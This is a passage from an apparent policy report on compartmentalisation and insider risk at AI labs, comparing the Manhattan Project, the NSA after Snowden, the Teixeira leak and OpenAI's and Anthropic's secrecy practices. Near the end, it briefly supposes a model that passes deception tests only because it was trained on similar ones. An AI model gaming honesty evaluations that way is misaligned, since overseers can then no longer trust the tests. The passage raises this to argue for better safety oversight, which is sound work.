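After Fuchs's arrest, suspicion fell on foreign-born scientists as a group. Senator John Bricker said the case confirmed his opposition to using them on atomic projects. Harwell's security officer had already argued for doubting foreign-born staff because of the "hidden part of their life" spent abroad, a phrase Kassimeris and Price quote from a biography of Fuchs. Peierls's case shows how unreliable that reasoning could be. He was born in Germany, had a Russian wife and had visited the Soviet Union. MI5 intercepted his letters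 in 1947 and found nothing of interest. It investigated him again in 1949, when he and Fuchs were the two prime suspects for the spy in the decoded messages.

### What the compartments cost

Edward Condon, the physicist Oppenheimer had chosen as his deputy, resigned on 26 April 1943 after about six weeks. He told Oppenheimer that compartments meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back", according to Seidel. Condon mainly objected to the barriers between Los Alamos and the project's other sites. Groves had recently complained that Oppenheimer had discussed the work with the director of the Chicago laboratory.

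Condon also gave personal reasons for resigning. According to the biographical article *Edward Condon*, he wrote that he would be more useful at Westinghouse, his previous employer, and that the security rules worried him so much that he would become depressed and ineffective. He was also upset that Oppenheimer had not stood up to Groves. His resignation was a documented loss to the laboratory, and Seidel writes that Oppenheimer never managed to replace him. But Condon left before the laboratory had done much of its research, so his warning that compartments would obstruct the work was a prediction.

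Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist at the Chicago laboratory, argued that compartments had delayed the bomb by keeping apart scientists who could have solved problems together. Szilard knew the work well, but he was also one of Groves's fiercest opponents. In a 1965 interview published by the Nuclear Museum, Groves recalled a warning that Szilard wanted scientists to run the project and would resist a general even more than he had resisted its previous leaders. The length of any delay is a matter of opinion, because there was no second Manhattan Project without compartments for comparison.

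When security officials recommended ending the surveillance of Szilard in June 1943, Groves insisted on continuing it "despite the barrenness of the results", according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*. He reasoned that one letter or phone call every three months would be enough to pass on vital information, and that they could not disregard Szilard until they knew he was completely reliable. Surveillance could never have proved that, however long it found nothing. Groves held Szilard, a foreign-born critic, to this standard, but a few months later he accepted Fuchs on a British assurance.

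Other evidence supports the more modest claim that separating scientists obstructed their work. In an official history written in 1946 and excerpted in Los Alamos Science (1983), David Hawkins wrote that the lack of a single organisation in one place had "seriously hampered" even the earliest calculations for the bomb. The project created Los Alamos for that reason. Hawkins was describing the effects of scattered teams as well as secrecy. His account is also not entirely independent, because he had been one of Oppenheimer's administrators. Groves's decision to allow the colloquium is better evidence in one respect, because he thought it dangerous but still judged that the laboratory needed it, at least for morale.

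Groves's claim that compartments kept people on their tasks is also testimony, and he had imposed the compartments himself. *Groves and the Scientists*, by Goldberg (1995), helps explain why he disagreed with Condon and Szilard. Groves saw the scientists' work as one of many critical parts of the project, and most of the people he managed were not doing research. Workers at Oak Ridge and Hanford made the material for the bombs without knowing its purpose, so his rule was at least compatible with running a factory. He made an exception for scientists who had to solve new problems together.

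## The National Security Agency after Snowden: joint approval for cleared staff

General Groves admitted Klaus Fuchs to the Manhattan Project on a British assurance. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, had much more information about Edward Snowden when it let him work on its networks. He was an American who had worked for the CIA. Investigators had examined his background twice, and he had passed two polygraph tests. As a contractor in Hawaii in 2012 and 2013, he removed about 1.5 million classified documents, and newspapers began publishing some of them in June 2013.

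The NSA responded to Snowden's leaks with joint approval, the measure AI labs now use for model weights. Auditors later checked how far the agency had carried out this and other reforms. Nobody outside the labs has been able to make a similar check of an AI company.

### What Snowden's checks covered

Snowden got his Top Secret clearance in 2005, when a University of Maryland research centre sponsored him for a job at its reception desk. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), the only adverse item in the clearance investigation was that a woman who knew him did not recommend him for access to classified information. A counsellor recommended him without reservations, and he passed a polygraph.

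The CIA hired Snowden as a technician in 2006. His supervisor at an overseas post recorded six counselling sessions about his behaviour between October 2007 and April 2008. In March 2009 an NSA contractor sponsored him, and the NSA looked him up in the intelligence agencies' shared clearance database. It found nothing adverse and approved him about a week later. An entry about him appeared in the database soon afterwards, but the NSA didn't learn of it at the time. The CIA saw the entry, and in 2010 it refused to give him access to its information. The entry's contents are redacted in the review.

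Snowden's clearance came up for periodic reinvestigation in 2010. The private company that did the work for the government finished in May 2011 and reported nothing adverse. After the leaks, the government's counterintelligence office judged the reinvestigation "incomplete". The investigators had not tried to verify his CIA employment or speak to his supervisors there. They had not independently checked his report of a past security violation, and they found no character references beyond the two he had listed, his mother and his girlfriend.

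The missing information was in another US agency's files and its staff's memories, not in closed archives. A proper reinvestigation would have found that Snowden quarrelled with his managers, which is common. It might also have found the reason for the CIA's refusal, and that might have been enough to keep him out. It probably would not have revealed a plan to leak documents, since he began his mass copying more than a year later.

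The Century Foundation published a response calling the committee's public summary one-sided and "aggressively dishonest". The committee did not interview Snowden or his co-workers, so its account of his character and motives needs particular caution. The criticisms of the 2011 check are more reliable because they come from the counterintelligence office's own review.

### Access that came with the job

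In Hawaii, Snowden was a systems administrator, someone who keeps computers and networks running. His work included moving large numbers of files between internal servers for other staff. The NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, said that the agency had given Snowden "the responsibility and the trust to do this job", according to DVIDS's *Alexander*. Administrators need to move files but rarely need to read them, and Snowden could do both. The NSA's monitoring systems did not flag his traffic as abnormal, because transferring a lot of data was part of his normal work.

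Snowden took a job as an analyst with another contractor in March 2013, which gave him access to still more documents. His access had already been wide for a year, and it was not unusual. Alexander told Congress that about 1,000 administrators, most of them contractors, had that level of access in parts of the NSA's networks (The Washington Times, 2013).

### The two-person rule

Alexander soon announced what he called a "two-man rule", under which an administrator like Snowden could access or move key information only with another administrator present, according to LinuxSecurity. Alexander warned that the change would take time because the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix. Defense Daily's *Gen. Alexander Vows New Security Measures In Wake Of Snowden Affair* reported that the NSA was also considering allowing fewer employees to use thumb drives.

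The NSA eventually listed 40 reforms, which it called "Secure the Net". They included two-person control over transfers to removable media, fewer people with special access, and a move towards continuous checks on cleared staff. The House Intelligence Committee thought that a few fairly simple measures, including the two-person control, would have greatly reduced what Snowden took or stopped him. That is plausible, because joint approval works best against a person acting alone, and the published parts of the committee's review name no accomplice at the agency.

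Joint approval works less well in a large group, as the earlier example of a lab with 2,000 staff showed. At the same invented rate of hostility, 1,000 administrators would include about three hostile pairs on average. If deeper vetting made hostile staff ten times rarer, the average would fall a hundredfold, to about 0.03. A lab that could not vet anyone would reach the same average by cutting the group from 1,000 people to 100. Under joint approval, a shorter list can make up for weaker vetting, at least if hostile people are distributed randomly among the staff.

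Anne Neuberger became the NSA's first chief risk officer in 2014. She came to the post from finance, management and technology and had no background in risk management (Tuttle, 2015, *How the NSA's First CRO is Integrating Risk Management Into National Security*). She said the agency had "reached a point where a single individual can cause catastrophic harm", according to the Benton Institute's *Post-Snowden, NSA Crafts New Plan to Protect National Secrets*. She rated the risk of each programme and decision as low, medium or high and compared it with the value of the mission.

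Neuberger later told AI Frontiers that the agency "had to recognize that trusted insiders could pose real threats". It treated everyone, cleared or not, as a possible risk. Two authorised people had to sign off on high-risk tasks and decisions about sensitive data, insider-threat teams watched for unusual behaviour, and independent auditors looked for rule breaches. The NSA kept its clearances and polygraphs, so Neuberger's account is not a precedent for dropping vetting.

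### What the auditors found

The NSA's director wanted all 40 reforms finished by June 2015. That month the agency told Congress it had completed 34. The Department of Defense Inspector General then examined seven reforms that dealt with special access, visited four sites, and reported in August 2016 that two of the seven were fully effective.

| Reform | Auditors' verdict | What they found |
|---|---|---|
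| Sort administrators into tiers of access | Effective | Each tier has defined powers |
| Count the administrators | Effective | The NSA also withdrew special access from people who didn't need it |
| Two-person control of data centres and machine rooms | Partly effective | Unlocked server racks at three of the four sites |
| Second proof of identity when administrators log in | Partly effective | Some high-risk users still lacked it |
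| Software to monitor people with special access | Not effective | Monitoring did not cover everyone |
| Fewer people with special access | Not effective | The number rose steadily after people reapplied |
| Fewer people allowed to move data on removable media | Not effective | The number rose for a year after people reapplied |

The last two rows are the most worrying for any organisation that relies on short access lists. Before the leaks, the NSA didn't know how many people had special access. It could no longer produce the spreadsheet it had used to count them, and its list of people allowed to use removable media had become corrupted. Making people apply again was a sensible way to start over. But the agency compared the new totals with its old, unsupported estimates, declared a reduction, and then approved more and more people, though the numbers remain secret.

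Approvers see one reasonable request at a time, so an access list can grow even if they never make an obvious mistake. A lab could prevent this by capping the number of people on it, so that adding one person means removing another. Permissions that expire after each task, described earlier for model weights, would also help.

The auditors also found a weakness inside the rooms. Sites followed consistent procedures for authorising entry, but people who had entered could reach equipment that the rules said should be locked, and the NSA did not supervise them closely enough. Requiring two people at the door does little if one of them can then work alone at an unlocked rack.

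The NSA's officials agreed with the recommendations but thought the report gave their work too little credit. They called the progress "a good news story", given how quickly they had acted while running a global network, and pointed out that no set of controls removes insider risk entirely. The auditors accepted that the agency had been in a hurry but still thought it should have had a plan. Their results can't be generalized to all 40 reforms or the whole agency, because they picked seven reforms they considered especially important and did not choose the sites at random.

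The NSA's inspector general found that the agency still had not correctly set up two-person control of data centres by March 2018, according to Engadget's *NSA has yet to fix security holes that helped Snowden leaks*. The NSA (2018) accepted all the inspector general's recommendations. In July 2019, six years after Alexander announced the rule, Defense One (2019) reported that the inspector general was again citing data centres without proper two-person controls.

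These audits checked the locks, lists and software that joint approval depends on, but did not measure whether the second person looks carefully or ever refuses. The NSA had a large budget, legal power over its staff and close attention from Congress, yet it took years to get these controls right. A lab's announcement that it has introduced joint approval is therefore weak evidence that the rule works everywhere it should.

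### When agencies share too little

The NSA could have closed off far more of its information, but the US government had already had a bad experience with secrecy between agencies. In July 2004, the commission investigating the attacks of 11 September 2001 concluded that poor information-sharing among federal agencies was a primary contributing problem, as Government Executive's *Agencies criticized for overclassifying information* (2004) reported. The commission wanted agencies to prioritise sharing information over withholding it.

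The shift began before its report came out. An NSA newsletter from March 2004, published in The Intercept's *New IPT* (2018), announced a team to share raw data, analysis and finished intelligence with those who needed it. By 2016 the NSA was telling the Pentagon's auditors that policies such as "need to share versus need to know", along with a computing system shared by all the intelligence agencies, had completely changed how its technical staff worked.

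Wider sharing increases the damage each insider can do. Some of the documents Snowden took came from the NSA's internal network, and others from the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS), a top-secret network that serves many agencies. There is no public estimate of how much of his access resulted from the changes after 2001. Those changes also let analysts act on warnings from other agencies that they would otherwise never see, so they were not simply a mistake, though attacks prevented by sharing are harder to count than leaks.

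### Jack Teixeira and need-to-know

Ten years after Snowden, another computer technician leaked documents from JWICS. Jack Teixeira, a junior member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained systems for an intelligence unit on Cape Cod. He posted secrets to an online chat group, at first as text and later as photographs of documents. The FBI arrested him in April 2023 and assessed that the posts had begun as early as February 2022.

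Need-to-know was an official rule throughout, but it made little difference. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) explains that some staff believed anyone with a clearance and a JWICS account could read whatever they found there. Part of the problem was the main government definition, under which the holder of a secret decides whether the next person needs it. This works when an officer hands over a folder, but on a network the reader decides what to open.

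Teixeira needed an account to maintain the system but did not need to read the intelligence on it. His unit blurred the difference further by encouraging technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings, which it called "know your why", to show them why their work mattered. Oppenheimer had made much the same case for open discussion at Los Alamos. The inspector general found that the unit's briefings gave technicians more secret information than they needed and made it harder to question anyone's curiosity.

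Colleagues saw Teixeira reading intelligence in the summer of 2022 and copying some of it onto a note in September. In October he asked detailed questions at a briefing and tried to answer others with information he should not have had. His superiors told him to stop, but he kept his account, and in January 2023 someone saw him reading intelligence again. Three people understood their duty to tell security officials the full story but intentionally did not, and some in the unit feared that security would "overreact".

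According to the inspector general, a prompt report would have shortened the leak by several months, though it could not have prevented the posts before that summer. Night shifts gave the leaker another opportunity, because crews of three looked after the building, members sometimes worked alone for hours, and their printing was not controlled. The Air Force later disciplined 15 people, from a staff sergeant to a colonel, according to Defense One (2023).

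According to the inspector general's evidence, the unit accepted need-to-know in principle but did not use it to limit access. Its main safeguard was Teixeira's clearance, and the other was an order to stop looking at material he could still open. Software that let him repair the system without opening its contents would have protected the documents even if all his colleagues had stayed silent. RAND's separate encryption keys for research compartments serve the same purpose.

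Teixeira's background check did find some negative information, but the officials who judged the case granted the clearance and did not pass the details to his unit. Once he was cleared, the information had no effect on what he could read. The inspector general thought that the unit might have acted sooner if it had known, and that the findings could have justified closer monitoring.

### A budget for risk

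In a 2004 report to the Pentagon, JASON, a group of scientific advisers to the US government, objected that existing rules classified a document by the damage its disclosure could do. It proposed that officials also consider the chance that sharing it in a particular case would lead to a leak. Showing someone a document once on a secure screen, which JASON called "soft access", is less risky than giving them a paper copy, or "hard access" (The Washington Times, 2004).

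JASON wanted the government to begin by deciding how much loss it could tolerate, for instance a certain number of secret documents a year. The figure has to be above zero, because any use of information carries some risk. Officials would then share more until they reached the limit. Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004) quotes the group as saying that trying to minimise risk "is the wrong metric". The aim is to get as much information as possible to people who can use it, while staying within that limit.

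A lab could apply the idea to staff with unverifiable histories. Suppose it can tolerate losing one sensitive document a year on average. It guesses that the chance of a leak is 1 in 100,000 each time a fully vetted employee views a document on screen, and assumes 1 in 20,000 for someone it could only partly vet. It treats a paper copy as ten times as risky as a viewing. The following allowance would bring the expected loss to one document a year.

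| Access allowed in a year | Number | Expected documents lost |
|---|---|---|
| Viewings by fully vetted staff | 40,000 | 0.4 |
| Viewings by partly vetted staff | 10,000 | 0.5 |
| Paper copies for fully vetted staff | 1,000 | 0.1 |

With a yes-or-no clearance, the lab would have to shut the partly vetted staff out or trust them as much as everyone else. A budget lets them work, but each document they open uses up five times as much of it as it would for other staff. JASON had a similar group in mind. A passage quoted in Reason's *Open-Source National Security* notes that police, firefighters and medics historically had almost no access to national intelligence but now critically needed it.

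The weakness is that the probabilities are guesses. Nobody knows how much more likely a researcher with closed records is to leak, and a manager who simply assigned a high number to everyone from China would in effect be excluding people by nationality. Averages can also mislead, because most employees never leak anything while one may take 1.5 million documents. An average loss of one document a year could therefore reflect a small chance of disaster.

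A personal limit would partly address this. At 500 documents a month, copying 1.5 million would take 250 years. But the limit would have to cover administrators, and a lab that exempted them because their jobs involve moving files would repeat the NSA's mistake. Secrecy News also noted that JASON did not consider how the existing system serves agencies' political and bureaucratic interests, or the obstacles to replacing it.

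Counting documents makes little sense for a training recipe that fits on one page. For a particular technical capability, JASON suggested setting a tolerable probability of compromise instead. If a lab accepts a 5 percent chance of losing its best recipe to an insider, and each fully vetted person adds a risk of 1 in 400, about 20 such people can know it. If the lab counts a partly vetted researcher as twice the risk, including one means leaving out two fully vetted people.

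## What compartments cost: OpenAI's closed projects and studies of secrecy at work

If only 20 people may know a lab's best training recipe, everyone else has to do their research without it. Some will repeat experiments a closed team has already run, and others will wait for permission to ask a question. RAND's experts disagreed about whether stronger security justified losses like these, and Condon's and Szilard's statements about the Manhattan Project were opinions. No AI lab is known to have published measurements of its research output before and after introducing compartments. The evidence comes from statements by lab staff and from studies of other organisations, mostly far removed from AI research.

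### OpenAI's tents

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was running important projects under "information tenting", which restricts a project's code, data and discussions to people admitted to it. The main example was o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, which OpenAI developed in 2024 under the codename Strawberry. Only employees admitted to the project could discuss it in shared office space, according to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*.

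SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays one person's complaint to the newspaper that "you either had everything or nothing". The same person added that the company had since begun giving people access to only the things they needed. When a tent had only one level of access, an engineer who needed a single result from the o1 team could either learn the whole project or go without, so the company had to either slow that engineer down or add another name to its most sensitive list. A summary like the one Dr. Chen received in RAND's example avoids that choice.

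SiliconANGLE also reports that tenting made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. The claim comes from a few unnamed people, none of whom gave a figure. Around the same time, OpenAI put fingerprint scanners on some areas, kept its most sensitive technology on computers with no internet connection, and required approval before internal systems could connect to outside networks. It also vetted staff more closely, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. An engineer who found work slower in 2025 would have had trouble telling how much of the delay came from tenting.

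The changes began in the summer of 2024 and sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Tents cannot prevent this, because any customer can collect those answers. Tents protect the methods behind the model, which DeepSeek would not have needed. OpenAI said it was not responding to any particular breach and was investing in security to "lead the industry", according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*.

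Calvin French-Owen, an engineer at OpenAI from May 2024 until June 2025, described the company in an essay on his website, calv.info, a week after the newspaper did. He called it a "very secretive place" where he couldn't tell anyone in detail what he was working on, and said that groups on Slack, the company's chat system, had different permissions. He wrote this just after describing how closely the press and social media watched OpenAI, so he may have been thinking mainly of outsiders.

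The rest of the essay suggests that secrecy hadn't paralysed OpenAI. French-Owen helped build Codex, the company's coding agent, which about 17 people took from the first line of code to launch in seven weeks. When they asked the ChatGPT team for help, two engineers arrived the next day. But Codex was a product OpenAI wanted to sell within months, so this example can't show how easily an outsider could have borrowed two researchers from the o1 project.

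It also shows why duplicated work is a poor measure of the harm secrecy does. The company had three or four Codex prototypes before it chose one to launch, and its code contained about half a dozen libraries for jobs such as managing queues. French-Owen attributed this to a habit of acting without asking permission and the lack of a central planning committee. A lab that counted duplicated projects after introducing compartments would have to subtract the ones it would have had anyway.

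A before-and-after comparison would also have failed at OpenAI, because the company grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 during French-Owen's year there. A lab could learn more by introducing compartments in a few teams at a time and recording how long each team waits for answers from others. The teams still working in the open would show how growth and better tools were changing those waits for everyone.

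### Need-to-know at Anthropic

Dario Amodei described Anthropic's approach on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023, about a year before the changes at OpenAI. Anthropic had found changes to its models' design that made training more efficient, which it called compute multipliers because each was worth as much as having more chips. Over the previous few months, it had begun telling people about a given multiplier only if they needed to know. As a result, only a very small number of staff could leak all the multipliers, though more could leak one.

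Amodei said that a leaker and a spy are both guaranteed "if you're a 1000 person company and everyone knows every secret." He exaggerated only slightly, since at the invented rate of 1 hostile person in 400, a company of 1,000 would have about a 92 percent chance of containing at least one. Anthropic had about 150 people at the time, for which the same rate gives a chance of about 31 percent. Amodei introduced the rules while the company was small, when a new habit disrupts fewer people and few staff already know everything.

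Amodei didn't describe the rules' drawbacks. He accepted that a state could still steal the weights of the company's best model if it made the theft a top priority, so he wasn't claiming that compartments were enough.

In the same interview, Amodei recalled writing an early document about what makes AI models improve and showing it to only a few people. He was partly inspired by Leo Szilard, who had kept his own early discoveries secret. By 2023 Amodei thought nobody would learn anything new from the document. Closed projects should therefore have an end date, or the lab will keep working under the drawbacks of secrecy after the secret has lost its value.

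### Twelve teams and 66 pairings

Suppose a lab has 12 research teams. Any two might have something useful to tell each other, which makes 66 possible pairs. If the lab divides the teams into four compartments of three, each compartment contains three pairs, so 12 pairs can still share information freely and the other 54 need an approved transfer.

| Compartments | Teams in each | Pairings free to talk | Pairings that need approval | Teams one spy can learn from |
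|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 66 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 30 | 36 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 54 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 60 | 2 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 66 | 1 |

In the table, each team in a compartment of *g* teams can talk freely to *g* − 1 others, so the 12 teams have 12 × (*g* − 1) / 2, or 6 × (*g* − 1), open pairings. The lab therefore closes six pairings for each team it removes from a spy's reach, whether it is making its first division or its last.

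Some teams have little to say to each other, so closing 54 of 66 pairings, or 82 percent, can affect a smaller share of the lab's useful conversation. Suppose the teams have 200 useful exchanges a day and the lab groups the teams that talk to each other most, so that 140 exchanges stay inside a compartment. The other 60 become approval requests, which take reviewers six hours a day at six minutes each. If the lab drew the boundaries at random, about 164 exchanges would cross them, and the reviews would take more than 16 hours.

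Grouping teams that talk constantly into one compartment also helps a spy, because those teams are probably working on ideas that fit together, and a spy in the compartment would learn all of them. Dividing staff at random would protect the lab better but disrupt its work much more.

Six hours of reviewing is less than one full-time job, but staff can spend far more time waiting. A reviewer working eight hours could handle 80 such requests a day. If requests arrive at random times, the average wait is about nine minutes at 60 a day and almost an hour at 76, because the reviewer then has hardly any spare time to catch up. A lab that staffs the desk for an average day will therefore have long delays before a big training run, when more people have questions.

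The reviewer may also be in a meeting or need to ask the project's lead. If each of the 60 requests takes two hours to answer, researchers spend 120 hours a day waiting. Most of them can do other work meanwhile, so if they lose only a quarter of that time, the loss is 30 hours a day, or a day's work for nearly four people. In a lab with ten researchers per team, that would be about 3 percent of the research staff.

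None of this includes the questions that teams never ask. In the lab with four compartments, a team that learns a method doesn't work can freely tell only two other teams. The other nine may try the same method, and they won't request the result because they don't know it exists. The approval system doesn't record this repeated work, so a lab that judges its compartments by the length of the queue will underestimate how much they slow research.

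### Studies of secrecy at work

The study set in the workplace most like an AI lab is *Knowledge protection in firms* (2018), which examined HP Labs, Hewlett-Packard's research arm. The researchers spent two days at one site and interviewed five people, from a research engineer to the lab's director, for about 90 minutes or more each. They had expected to hear that security rules hurt decisions or creativity, but the staff complained more often about delay.

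In one software project, HP put identifying tags in each copy of the source code to trace leaks. Several staff thought the method worked, but it delayed the code's distribution and made the project take longer, even though nobody had lost access to anything. In another case, the law required a partner in a developing country to encrypt messages, while HP's auditing rules required plain text, and resolving the conflict caused delays and extra work. The study points out that firms rely on both secrecy and being first to market, so a security rule that protects secrecy can hurt a firm's chance of being first if it slows a project.

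Five people are too few for a measurement, and all five had stayed at a lab with these rules. HP also kept most of its technical research open to its own staff and guarded clients' and government information more tightly, because it did not expect other leading technology firms to spy on it. An AI lab that fears foreign intelligence services can't assume it won't be spied on. The complaint about delay probably applies to AI labs too, and the problem may be worse in a field where secrets lose their value so quickly.

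Informal conversation could partly remedy the problem of questions nobody asks. In one of the interviews, the HP employee who dealt with other business units valued it because it helped people find the approved route to information. A researcher without access to something could ask a colleague how to request it. OpenAI's rule against discussing o1 in communal space would have prevented some of these conversations as well as leaks. A lab could instead publish a list of subjects with a contact for each, although for the most secret projects even the subject may reveal too much.

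The effect of compartments on loyalty is harder to see than the delay they cause. In *Should I Keep a Secret*, Hannah (2005) conducted survey interviews with 111 employees of two high-tech companies. The study distinguished access restrictions, which keep people away from a secret, from handling procedures, which specify what people may do with a secret they already know. Employees more familiar with the access restrictions felt less obliged to protect the company's secrets, while those more familiar with the handling procedures felt more obliged. How strictly employees thought the company enforced the rules affected both relationships.

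Employees may see a locked door as a sign of distrust, but instructions for handling a secret as a sign that somebody trusted them with it. The study found only associations, though, and employees who already felt distrusted may have paid more attention to the rules that shut them out. It also measured what employees felt they owed the company, not whether they leaked anything. The setting is fairly similar to an AI lab, but most of those 111 employees probably lacked the temptation of a researcher who could take a recipe to a competitor for a large salary.

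Even if access limits weaken loyalty, they can still reduce leaks. Suppose they cut the number of secrets the average employee knows by 90 percent but make each employee 20 percent more likely to leak what they know. The expected loss falls to 0.1 × 1.2, or 12 percent of what it was. Employees would have to become more than ten times as likely to leak for the limits to increase the expected loss. The damage to loyalty matters more for people inside the compartments, who still know the secrets kept there and may also be shut out of other projects.

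The largest study concerns secrecy between companies. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret. It lifted almost all of the orders at the end of November 1945, so an invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one filed in 1945 for only months. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this difference to compare long secrecy with short. To account for other wartime changes, the study compared each group with open patents of the same type and year.

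Secrecy delayed patents filed in 1940 and 1941 by about two and a half years on average. Among firms without contracts for war research, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely than those from 1940 to be cited by a later patent. In a separate estimate, the 1945 patents received about 1.65 times as many citations. Patent examiners added most of these citations to mark closely related inventions, so they show how much others built in the same area, not whether later inventors had read the patents. The gap appeared mainly in citing patents filed three or four years later and then faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of inventions.

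Firms with war research contracts showed no such drop in the likelihood of being cited. They could ask permission to share a secret invention with others, especially military suppliers, much as a researcher can ask for an approved transfer between compartments. This is encouraging for labs that allow such transfers, but sharing may not explain the result. The government also wanted to use the contractors' inventions, and that demand alone may have kept the work going.

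Firms that received many secrecy orders were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and those without war contracts reacted most. A researcher at an AI lab might similarly avoid a closed project if they had no prospect of publishing the work.

The orders did keep secrets. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became much more common in books and other patents only from 1945. Gross therefore found both a benefit and a drawback of secrecy, while interviews with frustrated employees can't show both. But the study's setting is very different from an AI lab. It concerns separate firms that faced prison for disclosure, and it excludes the Manhattan Project's patents. We can also infer little from delays of two and a half years about a transfer that takes two hours.

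### Inner and outer groups

A closed project separates staff who know about the work from those who don't. Some OpenAI employees already felt a similar division, though over computing power and other resources rather than secrecy. A former senior employee quoted in The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) said that anyone outside the company's main projects "always felt like a second-class citizen". Jerry Tworek, who led work on reasoning models, left in January 2026 after leaders reportedly refused requests for more staff and computing power.

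Tents could make this kind of resentment worse, because people outside them would lose information as well as resources, and couldn't check whether the favoured project deserved its share. But the example also suggests that secrecy isn't to blame for every unhappy team, since even a fully open lab has to decide who gets the chips.

Recruitment may suffer too. French-Owen wrote that OpenAI treated researchers as "mini-executives" who followed whatever interested them, and that good research managers were valuable because they connected many separate efforts. Compartments limit researchers' freedom to choose their work and managers' ability to connect it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also include a review of publications at ISL4. A young researcher who can't publish or describe past work in an interview may have trouble getting the next job, and would reasonably want more money in return.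 There are no public figures on how many candidates have turned down a lab for this reason.

Good security can also attract staff. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that researchers who care about safety might avoid a company that had leaked its models. He thought labs had a harder time competing on security than on safety research because much security work has to be kept quiet. Before accepting a job, candidates can therefore see the restrictions more easily than what they protect.

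*Listen Do You Want to Know a Secret*, in strategy+business, reports that employees tend to see rules on access and nondisclosure as confusing, invasive or heavy-handed. It advises managers to present secrecy as part of the company's strategy, as they already do with safety or ethics. This takes little effort, but it won't persuade a researcher who needs a file and can't get it. Managers also have limited time. Amodei already spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his on Anthropic's culture (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

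Some people may feel excluded because of where they were born. Design & Reuse reports that the attention to Chinese espionage has raised concerns about xenophobia in the industry, but it gives no example from OpenAI. Tents make it easier to exclude people on these grounds, because a project's leader can leave someone off the list without refusing a request. That person may not know the project exists, and so can't appeal.

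Access by role makes this harder to hide. If every engineer who maintains the training code gets the same permissions, a manager who wants to leave one of them out has to say so. The lab can also check the lists. Suppose 100 engineers do similar work, and the lab has admitted only 5 of the 20 born in China (25 percent) to a project but 40 of the 80 born elsewhere (50 percent). The gap doesn't prove discrimination, because the groups may have different skills, but somebody outside the project should ask the manager for the reasons. Access by role does make the lists longer, since some people in each role will get files they never use.

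### Safety staff who can't see enough

Compartments can also hide a model's faults from the people whose job is to find them. Suppose a safety team tests whether a new model deceives its users, and the model passes. The training team had trained the model on very similar tests, so it may have learned to pass them without becoming more honest. The training team doesn't know which tests the safety team uses, and the safety team can't read the training data. Both teams have followed their access rules, and the lab releases the model with more confidence than it should have.

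An engineer at HP described the usual workaround. If the company was about to make a serious mistake, the engineer would share restricted information with the right person and explain that preventing the mistake was the only reason for sharing it. A lab that enforced its compartments perfectly would lose these warnings, but allowing them means relying on staff to judge which rules to break, and a spy could use the same excuse to ask questions.

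Compartments can also make whistleblowing harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend reporting channels and whistleblower protections starting at ISL2. But once each compartment has its own nondisclosure agreement, an engineer who sees something dangerous in a closed project may not be allowed to tell colleagues outside it the details, and the managers inside it may have approved the work. The lab needs at least one person outside the project's chain of command whom anyone may tell anything, and the nondisclosure agreement should name that person.

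Outsiders depend on these internal checks because labs publish little about closed work. French-Owen thought OpenAI had more people working on safety than its critics assumed, but wrote that most of their work went unpublished. If the lab's safety staff can't see a project either, nobody independent of the project can see it.

Summaries help less with safety than with ordinary research. Dr. Chen knew what she wanted to learn about the training recipe, so a colleague could write it down for her. A safety researcher is often looking for something that the project's staff haven't noticed and so can't summarise. Safety staff therefore need the right to read whatever underlying material they choose. The project's leader could object, but someone else should decide.

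This right creates the same gap as letting senior staff enter every compartment. Suppose five safety reviewers can enter all 20 of a lab's compartments. If the lab instead appointed ten reviewers and gave each of them access to four compartments, every compartment would have two reviewers. At the usual invented rate of 1 hostile reviewer in 400, the expected number of compartments open to a hostile reviewer would fall from 0.25 to 0.1, even with twice as many reviewers.

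The drawback is that some dangers appear only when someone puts two projects together, as with the practice tests. Twenty compartments make 190 pairs. Each reviewer covers six of them, so at least 130 pairs would have no reviewer who knows both sides. The reviewers could meet and compare findings, but they would have to share enough to notice a connection, and a hostile reviewer would hear it too. A lab might let one or two people read everything and vet them more deeply than anyone else, much like the custodians in the SL5 draft.

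Handling rules are an easier way to open some of the less valuable material. The lab can let more people read a file, mark each copy and log who opened it. The lab in the HP study was content with open sharing as long as it could check later who had looked. Hannah's results suggest that staff may even feel more responsible under such rules. But a log protects the lab only if someone reads it. Google recorded Linwei Ding's file transfers for more than a year and a half before anyone searched the records.
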